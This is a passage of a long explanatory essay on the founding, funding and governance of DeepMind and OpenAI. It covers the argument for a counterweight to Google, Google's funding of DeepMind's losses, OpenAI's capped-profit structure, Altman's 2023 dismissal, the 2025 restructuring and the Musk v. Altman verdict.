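At the trial, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, supported the premise about power. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity. If he is right on both points, leaving Google alone in front and competing with it would both be dangerous.

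### Did Hassabis want sole control?

The trial exhibits contain a lot about what OpenAI's founders thought Hassabis wanted, but very little from Hassabis himself. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints his best-known email to Musk with his name restored. In it, he warned that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. He might have written that because he wanted to keep AI for himself or because he was worried about safety.

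In July 2018, Zilis also passed on a rumour that some of DeepMind's inner circle met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared Hassabis might spy on their messages. One of her two sources was Altman, who ran the competing laboratory. Even if true, the rumour would be evidence that Hassabis was a controlling boss, but not that he planned to rule the world.

Better evidence comes from Mallaby, who found that Hassabis preferred a single AGI project with no serious competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that OpenAI's founders "torpedoed" such a plan. According to his account, reported by Windows Central, they did not trust Hassabis with so much power and wanted a "countervailing force". But in their emails, the founders conflated wanting to be the only one who builds AGI with wanting to be the only one who controls it afterwards. Hassabis told Mallaby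 that humanity should run AGI, and he had asked Google for an ethics board.

The argument for a counterweight holds even if Hassabis meant well, because Google owned DeepMind and Google's executives would have had the final say over AGI. Hassabis had no settled plan for handing it to humanity, and no power to make Google follow one. His position also depended on Google. Financial Express' *DeepMind leads Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat powered Google* described his move from chief executive to chair as part of a reorganisation that followed the departure of four senior researchers.

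Google's ownership of DeepMind, which it bought in 2014, is a much better reason for concern than the suspicion that Hassabis was evil. But this reason applies equally to any other laboratory that depends on a large company.

### A check on Google, or one more contestant?

Suppose first that Russell is right and the winner takes all. Adding a laboratory then leaves the number of winners at one and changes only who it might be. To take some invented numbers, say that a future in which Google controls AGI scores 50 out of 100, and one in which OpenAI controls it scores 80. If OpenAI has a one-in-ten chance of winning, its existence adds 3 points on average. If competition also leads both laboratories to test their systems less, and that costs 4 points, the world is worse off. In general, founding the second laboratory helps only if

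*p* × (*O* − *G*) > *c*,

where *p* is its chance of winning, *O* and *G* are the values of an OpenAI victory and a Google victory, and *c* is the harm that the competition does.

If OpenAI was irrelevant, as Musk wrote in his emails, *p* was close to zero, and even a small harm would outweigh the benefit. Karpathy wrote in January 2018 that a laboratory that could not seriously compete but published its research "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk and Karpathy concluded that OpenAI needed more money, but they could have concluded from the same reasoning that it should stop.

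In the version of the argument that Brockman and Musk gave in 2016, the winner does not take all, and two laboratories of similar strength can restrain each other. If so, a second laboratory would reduce the concentration of power. Customers and governments would have another supplier, and researchers who objected to what one laboratory was doing could leave for the other. But being first would also matter less, so there was less reason to fear Google's head start.

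A defender can answer that the size of Google's lead depends on whether it has a rival. Google might gain overwhelming power if it reached AGI ten years before anyone else, but not if a competitor were six months behind. This is a good answer, and probably the best case for founding OpenAI. But a ten-year lead would also give Google time to test its systems and fix them. With a competitor six months behind, it could spend at most six months on extra safety work without losing first place. Hassabis wanted one project partly to have that time. Whether someone accepts the counterweight argument depends largely on whether they fear a careful monopolist more than two laboratories racing each other.

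A counterweight to Google also needs to be a safer owner of AGI than Google, and OpenAI's founders were soon unsure that OpenAI would be. In his journal, Brockman asked whether they wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". In September 2017 he and Sutskever warned Musk that the structure under negotiation could make him the dictator they all feared Hassabis might become. After Musk left OpenAI, he became suspicious of its main investor, Microsoft. He wrote in 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and in 2023 that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

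By then Musk had a grievance against OpenAI, but the concern was reasonable. Altman had told him in 2020 that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", and few organisations apart from the largest technology companies could provide that. Having Google and Microsoft check each other is still better than having Google alone, but it is a much smaller benefit than the AI Altman had proposed, which "belongs to the world".

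### xAI and the newcomers' problem

Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. He testified that he had waited because he was unsure whether AI would do more harm than good. Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails, AGI governance* that Musk came to see this caution as "naïve". With the jury out of the room, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers observed that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company "in the exact same space".

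This was at least the third time that Musk had answered a leading laboratory by backing another one. He had backed OpenAI against Google in 2015 and turned to Tesla for the same purpose in 2018. The sentence about Google in Altman's original email would work just as well with the name of any other leader. Each new laboratory also gives the next founder more evidence that AI is coming anyway. Every founder may be acting sensibly given what the others are doing, but together they can produce the crowded contest they all say they fear.

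The argument can still be right even though many people can use it. A first rival ends a monopoly, while a fifth or sixth adds far less protection and still bids for the same chips and researchers. On that view, OpenAI had a much stronger case in 2015 than xAI had in 2023, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing. By the same reasoning, newcomers should show that the existing laboratories do not already check one another, and that they themselves would be safer owners.

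xAI does badly on the second part. SpaceX, which Musk runs, bought it in February 2026. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, reports that every co-founder except Musk has gone, along with more than 50 of the researchers and engineers who worked on its Grok models. Musk has not dropped the argument. In August 2026 he was again explaining why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, and Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of the reason he gave.

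## Who paid for the research

Wealthy individuals first funded both DeepMind and OpenAI, but each lab turned to a large technology company less than four years after it was founded. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and OpenAI took its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019. The founders of both labs wanted more computers and researchers than their early backers would pay for, and few organisations except the largest technology companies could supply them.

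### DeepMind's first investors

The angel investor David Gammon wanted his wife and three sons to approve his investment in DeepMind, so Hassabis and Suleyman had to persuade them too. Gammon warned that his youngest son, who was still in middle school, would vote against anything he could not follow. Hassabis did not enjoy pitching to a fourteen-year-old, but the family voted unanimously to approve the investment. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* retells the story from Mallaby's biography.

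In December 2010 Founders Fund, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind. DeepMind's founders accepted because nobody else was offering that much for research with no product in view. Thiel wanted them to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis persuaded him that there were good reasons to stay in London, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

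Hassabis met Musk through Thiel, and Musk invested $5 million, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay based partly on Hassabis's biography. By late 2012 DeepMind had raised about $12 million. It then bid $10 million in an auction for a company made up of little more than the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever. Google won with a bid of $44 million.

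For the next round, Hassabis was counting on $65 million, including $10 million from Founders Fund, which broke its promise to invest. He found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing payroll. Huxiu puts the round at $25 million, of which $13.6 million came from Solina Chau on behalf of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. DeepMind may have raised more. Its *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show about £32 million (more than $50 million) in cash at the end of 2013, after a loss of £6.6 million.

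At that rate of spending, DeepMind could have lasted almost five more years, but it sold itself a month later. Hassabis planned to spend much more, and he was tired of asking for money. He told Mallaby that his endless conversations with investors were "inane" and that he felt his brain was atrophying.

### The sale to Google

Google first approached DeepMind through an unsolicited email from Alan Eustace, who was assembling AI teams for Larry Page. Page told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build something like Google, or use the existing Google to build AGI. Hassabis thought this was a good argument. He recalled thinking, "I'll get a shitload of computers and then I'll solve intelligence."

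Hassabis had offers for DeepMind besides Google's. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner and was very enthusiastic about AGI. When Hassabis brought up virtual reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, so Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not really believe in AGI. Facebook offered more money than Google, according to *Book review*. Musk proposed that Tesla or SpaceX buy DeepMind instead. Google offered plenty of computers and research money, and accepted conditions about DeepMind's independence.

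Press reports of what Google paid for DeepMind ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price at more than $500 million, and Mallaby gives $650 million. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing pounds with dollars. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes On Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* gives the price as 400 million pounds, about $660 million at the time.

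The share register also fits the higher figure. Hassabis owned 3,435,605 of the company's 16,406,358 shares, or 20.9%. At $650 million, his stake was worth $136 million, the amount Mallaby says Hassabis received. The match is weaker evidence if Mallaby calculated one number from the other. Founders Fund held 27%, worth about $178 million. This was more than any single founder held, though the three founders together owned about 31%. Musk's 3% would have brought him roughly $20 million.

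### How Google covered the losses

DeepMind became far more expensive to run after the sale. DeepMind (2016) reported expenses of £38.2 million for 2014 and £54.2 million for 2015. By 2019 they had reached £717 million, nearly 19 times the 2014 figure. The company lost £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019.

Google lent DeepMind much of the money it needed to keep operating, then forgave the debt. DeepMind's 2019 accounts record that Google Ireland Holdings, a related company, waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest, a little less than DeepMind's combined losses from 2017 to 2019.

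The first profit came in 2020. The figures below, in millions of pounds, are from the UK accounts and press reports of them.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | +102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | +61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | +113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | +174 |

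DeepMind's revenue tripled in 2020, but it sold its research only to other Alphabet companies. A source told CNBC that the jump might be "creative accounting", a remark repeated in TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). Alphabet could set any price for the research and so decide whether DeepMind made a profit.

The later accounts support that suspicion, although nothing in them looks improper. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) defines revenue as payment from other companies in the group for research and development. Revenue has exceeded expenses by 6% to 19% every year since 2020, and it fell when expenses fell in 2022 and 2024. An ordinary business cannot count on customers to pay more whenever its costs rise, so Alphabet was probably reimbursing DeepMind's costs and adding a margin, a common arrangement within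 multinational groups.

The profits are therefore a poor measure of whether DeepMind was worth the money to Google. Its technology reduced power consumption in Google's data centres and helped the self-driving company Waymo, but the accounts put no value on that work. They do show how much DeepMind depended on Google. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 still relies on a written assurance that Google will support the company for at least twelve months. This wording is routine in a subsidiary's accounts, but Hassabis's plan for AGI needed decades of support.

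### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quotes a November 2015 email in which Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He said the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided.

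OpenAI's nonprofit received about 13% of the money pledged to it. Tax filings show $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, according to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*. OpenAI (2024) gave a similar total in its first public reply to Musk's lawsuit, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

The figure given at the trial for Musk's contribution was $38 million, which is consistent with the "less than $45 million" in OpenAI's 2024 statement. OpenAI did not itemise the gifts in that statement, so it is unclear whether it rounded up or counted something that the trial figure excludes. On either figure, Musk gave no more than about a third of the donations. In a 2022 text message to Altman, he claimed to have provided "almost all" of the first two rounds of funding and most of the third. That may be more accurate for OpenAI's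 first year or two than for the whole period.

To keep his promise literally, Musk would have had to give OpenAI about $900 million more. But the pledge had no public timetable, and OpenAI stopped depending on donations once it had a for-profit company.

The shortage became serious in 2017, when Musk suspended his quarterly payments during the argument over who would control that company. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Altman testified that OpenAI was operating "on a shoestring" and that in 2018 it raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it wanted, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, was one of the major donors. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that he would continue to donate, but he had stopped all payments by 2020, as Delouya, Gold and Maruf report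 in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*.

### The first Microsoft deal

OpenAI first turned to Microsoft for cheap computing, three years before Microsoft invested. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which OpenAI would get $60 million worth of compute on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million over three years. In return, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's machine-learning software and "evangelize" it to other developers.

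Musk replied that the terms made him "feel nauseous". Altman said he had reacted the same way to the marketing clause and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. Four days later an aide told Musk that Microsoft would go ahead "for a full $50m", with no obligation to promote anything and either side free to leave at any time. The $50 million was probably the size of the discount. Musk accepted, provided that Microsoft did not use the deal in its advertising.

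The discount was worth more than a third of all the donations OpenAI received through 2021. It shows that a technology company would subsidise OpenAI, at least on this scale, without owning any of it.

### Sutskever's argument about hardware

Sutskever explained why OpenAI would soon need much more in an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing and cannot improve it quickly. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The amount of computation a laboratory can do in about ten days therefore limits what it can discover.

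OpenAI had 600 graphics processors that summer, enough for 6,000 chip-days of calculation in ten days. An idea that only works in a model needing 50,000 chip-days would have taken 83 days to test, so by Sutskever's reasoning OpenAI would probably never have found out that it works. With the 5,000 chips he asked for, the same test would have taken ten days.

This had mattered less a few years earlier, when researchers could not easily combine many chips for one experiment. A company with a huge cluster could run more experiments than a university, but not much bigger ones. Then Facebook trained an image-recognition model on 256 chips and got almost the full benefit of every chip. In an earlier email, Sutskever had estimated that a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

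Sutskever believed that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 chips for exploring ideas and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He had also heard that heavy use at Brain reduced DeepMind's quotas. If so, DeepMind had to compete for chips even inside Google.

If his estimate of 100,000 chips at Google Brain was right, Brain had 167 times as many as OpenAI. But it could not have used them all on one experiment. If getting 256 chips to work together was still a notable result, the two labs' experiments differed in size much less than their chip counts did.

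Sutskever compared computers to a particle accelerator, without which no amount of cleverness will reveal how the universe works. He did not claim that they were enough, and he listed several ideas that AI still lacked. But his emphasis had changed a great deal in 17 months. In February 2016 he had told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that big clusters played "a less important role".

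The 5,000 chips would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially, although Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He was asking for money, and some of his forecasts were far too optimistic, such as that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But his estimate of the cost of competing was, if anything, too low.

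### Why Microsoft invested

By the end of 2018 OpenAI was renting computers from Google, the company it had been founded to compete with. That December Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. He also wrote that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. OpenAI was therefore in no immediate danger of closing, and he was raising money for much larger experiments.

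Microsoft funded OpenAI in 2019 partly out of fear of Google, as Musk had in 2015. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had warned chief executive Satya Nadella in an internal memo that Google and DeepMind were far ahead in AI. Huxiu reports that Microsoft's search team had tried for half a year to match Google's neural translation system, without success.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2020, according to Huxiu's dating of the second investment. It added $10 billion more, for a total of $13 billion by 2023. In October 2022, Musk read that OpenAI was in talks with Microsoft at a valuation of nearly $20 billion and texted Altman that this was a "bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad and reminded Musk that he had turned down shares.

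### Could donations have paid?

In May 2026 Brockman testified that OpenAI had spent $30 million on compute in 2017 and was now spending $50 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial*. Annual spending had grown nearly 1,700-fold in nine years, doubling about every ten months.

| Source of money | How long it would pay the 2017 bill | How long it would pay the 2026 bill |
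|---|---|---|
| All donations through 2021 ($133 million) | 4.4 years | 23 hours |
| The full pledge ($1 billion) | 33 years | 7 days |
| Microsoft's investment through 2023 ($13 billion) | 433 years | 95 days |

The pledge would have been more than enough for OpenAI in 2017 if donors had paid it. Donations stopped being a realistic way to fund OpenAI because it kept making its experiments larger and later had a product to run.

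Brockman was a defendant with a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, and these numbers helped his case. The 2026 bill presumably also includes the cost of answering customers' questions, which a research charity would not have to pay. Even if only a tenth of it went on research, that would be $5 billion a year, more than 37 times everything donors gave through 2021. Musk's side did not dispute that the founders feared in 2017 that donations would not cover the cost of AGI. His own court filing, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, acknowledges this.

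Donations alone could not have paid for what OpenAI became, but the company it set up in 2019, whose investors could earn only a limited return, was not necessarily the only alternative. Musk and Karpathy wanted Tesla to pay, and Brockman had considered an eventual government project. A nonprofit can also sell services or negotiate discounts, as OpenAI did with Azure.

The founders also had not run out of potential donors. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. He said that Holden Karnofsky, a potential donor, disliked the plan for a for-profit company and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. That amount would have paid for more than three years of compute at the 2017 rate, but not for the expansion Sutskever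 wanted.

Four months later Brockman reported to Musk on his conversations with possible backers. He wrote that there was an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Investors would expect a return, but how much they could earn and how much control they would get were still negotiable.

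## Attempts to keep control from the funders

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took money from Google and Microsoft, but they did not want either company to control AGI. DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board, a ban on military use and eventually a separate legal structure, and ended up with very little. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge of the company that took investors' money. The nonprofit's board had real legal powers, but when it used its greatest power and dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days.

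A laboratory is independent of its funder to the extent that someone else holds four powers: dismissing its leader, blocking a release, refusing a particular use of the technology, and owning the results, meaning the code, the trained models and the profits. Different people can hold these powers, just as a newspaper's owner may promise never to interfere with an article but keep the right to sack the editor. The power of dismissal often matters most, because a leader who fears losing the job may not use the others.

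Legal power and practical power can also differ. A board may legally dismiss a chief executive and then find that the staff will leave too. A donor with no vote can sometimes influence decisions by threatening to stop giving money.

### DeepMind's ethics board and the ban on military use

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to put DeepMind's technology to military use and to set up an ethics board. According to Mallaby, Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for the board. Google never published the terms or a list of members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board could forbid anything or only give advice.

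The board met at SpaceX in 2015. Mallaby writes that Hassabis invited Musk and Reid Hoffman in good faith, and that they used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. The board does not seem to have met again. Outside oversight was difficult because the people who knew enough about AGI to judge the project, and were rich enough not to need Google's approval, were also best placed to fund a competitor.

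By 2021 Google had a different arrangement. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board might well stop a dangerous release, but it could not protect DeepMind from Google because most of its members worked for Google.

The ban on military use also depended on Google's goodwill. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI weapons. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He may have changed his mind since the sale eleven years earlier. But nobody outside Google could enforce the original promise, so it gave DeepMind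 little power to refuse a use that Google wanted.

### DeepMind's attempt to separate, 2015 to 2021

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several separate businesses. DeepMind's founders hoped to use the change to get more independence and negotiated for years. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Olson, who broke the story in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, reported that they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. In *Supremacy* she writes that they called one version of the plan a "global interest company".

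British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. Nobody can sell such a company or collect dividends from it. If DeepMind had become one, and Google had not controlled its members, Google could have kept funding the laboratory but could not have replaced its board.

Hoffman offered $1 billion to support a separate DeepMind. That was about £750 million, enough to cover the laboratory's expenses for 16 months at the 2018 rate, or little more than a year at the 2019 rate. DeepMind would also have needed new sources of chips and revenue, since Alphabet supplied both. The founders could have resigned and started a new laboratory with Hoffman's money, but they would have had to leave behind DeepMind's code and patents, which Google owned.

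Mallaby describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. Pichai had good reasons to refuse a separation, because Google had paid for years of losses and would have given up control of the research just as it became valuable. According to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, in late April 2021 Google ended the talks and DeepMind told its staff.

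Google has kept the power to choose DeepMind's leader. When Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026, he became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Jeff Dean resigned at the same time to start a company called Discovery Loop. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Dean could get that freedom by leaving, but Axios reported that Google would still invest in Discovery Loop and provide its cloud computing.

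### Musk's terms for OpenAI

OpenAI's founders planned much stronger protections from the start. In November 2015 Altman told Musk by email that the laboratory would be a nonprofit. Its first directors would be the two of them and Sutskever, and two outsiders would join later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI published this email and others in December 2024, while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but the evidence about Musk's terms is mostly in his own words.

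Musk had doubts about the nonprofit from the beginning and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. By the summer of 2017 the other founders also wanted a for-profit company. That August, OpenAI's program beat leading players of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the change, and six weeks of negotiation followed.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the company. Shivon Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50% to 60%. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he did not care about the equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

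On 13 September Musk set out his plan for the board. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. The first-round investors, among whom Musk would have a supermajority, would appoint four. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

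The voting rules make the promise of quick change doubtful. Musk's four appointees would have a majority on a board of seven, but only half the votes on a board of eight. Adding a director required the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk could have used any two of his appointees to keep the eighth seat empty indefinitely. He may never have meant to do this. He wrote that good boards almost never fight over a single vote, and that if everyone else they invited to join was against them, "we should probably lose".

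Two days later, Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms, but on 20 September they wrote to him and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while admitting that he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

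Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They also admitted that they had neglected control because they were thinking about how much their shares might be worth in two or three years.

Musk answered nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them they could either start something of their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, but the staff did not want to work there, and he said goodbye to them at a meeting on 20 February 2018.

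The founders had kept their largest donor from taking control, but lost his donations as a result. In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever had credited the nonprofit's success to having both Musk and Altman in it, with Altman as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They had also questioned Altman's motives, and after Musk left, they had nobody of similar standing to counterbalance him.

### How the capped-profit company worked

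OpenAI announced its solution in March 2019. Investors would put money into a new company, OpenAI LP, that the nonprofit controlled. They could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps later.

If *I* is the amount invested, *m* the cap and *V* the investor's share of the profits before any limit, then the investor receives

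the smaller of *V* and *m* × *I*.

An investor who puts in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, can receive at most $1 billion. The cap has no effect if the investor's share comes to $300 million, but if it comes to $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the other $500 million goes to the nonprofit.

OpenAI first capped investors' returns at a hundredfold, a return that is extremely rare. When Google bought DeepMind, Founders Fund's shares were worth at most 77 times what it had paid, so one of the most successful AI investments of the decade would not have reached that cap. The cap was meant for a world in which AGI produced far larger profits than any company had ever made.

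The cap restricted what investors could earn, and separate rules kept them from taking control. The nonprofit's board ran the company, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, but it excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been achieved. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

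On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, block a release, forbid particular uses of its technology, and withhold the most important result from Microsoft, the main investor. DeepMind had none of these powers against Google. But OpenAI's board had no money or computers of its own and depended on Microsoft for both.

### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, the researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and also removed Brockman as chair. Microsoft had no vote and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

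The directors gave almost no details, so staff and investors had little reason to take their side. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

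Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody found a way to overrule it. But if almost all the staff had gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with very little left in it. Brockman and Sutskever had predicted in 2017 that the company would become more important than any individual, but during those five days the staff thought Altman mattered more.

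Microsoft helped to decide the outcome by offering jobs to Altman and OpenAI's employees, but it did not choose the new board. Altman gained the most, because any later director who considered dismissing him would know that most of the directors who had done so lost their seats.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the company in exchange for shares. Former employees and others objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. Investors had wanted a more ordinary company. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, could sharply cut its contribution if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of that year.

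The change went through in October. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, as SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* describes. Microsoft held about 27%, the Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. At first, however, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards.

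The restructuring removed the cap, so the investor in the earlier example would now keep all $1.5 billion. In return, the Foundation gets a share of the company's value from the first dollar. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $500 billion (an invented figure) before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI produced less than that, the nonprofit would do better under the new terms.

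| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better with shares than under the profit cap if OpenAI is only a very successful company, but far worse if AGI brings in the enormous profits that OpenAI designed the cap for. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

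Issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. SmartAsset reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all the money went to new shares, the buyers received about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake fell to roughly 22%. The Foundation's right to appoint the directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

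The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft stronger rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and covers models built after OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI's board used to decide alone whether the company had reached AGI, but an independent panel must now confirm any such announcement.

Altman still presents independence from investors as a safety measure. At an OpenAI event in autumn 2026, he said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because public investors might press it to put their expectations first. Private investors also have expectations, and OpenAI is seeking at least $30 billion from them, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, which also reported his remarks.

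### The lawsuit

Musk's case against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, could have settled whether its founders were free to change its structure at all. Musk argued that he had given OpenAI money for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken that trust and enriched themselves with Microsoft's help. He sought between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

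Musk had no written contract. In early 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, why anyone would hand over tens of millions of dollars without one. Toberoff replied that the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). They also denied that anyone had made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. The need to compete with Google is a good explanation of why OpenAI needed investors, and Musk himself had made a similar argument in January 2018. It explains less well why those investors should have unlimited returns, since OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft with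 returns capped.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He filed in 2024, and the jury found that any harm to him had come before the cutoff dates for his claims. Those dates were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 for different claims, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. OpenAI had sent Musk the announcement of its for-profit company before publishing it in 2019, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest.

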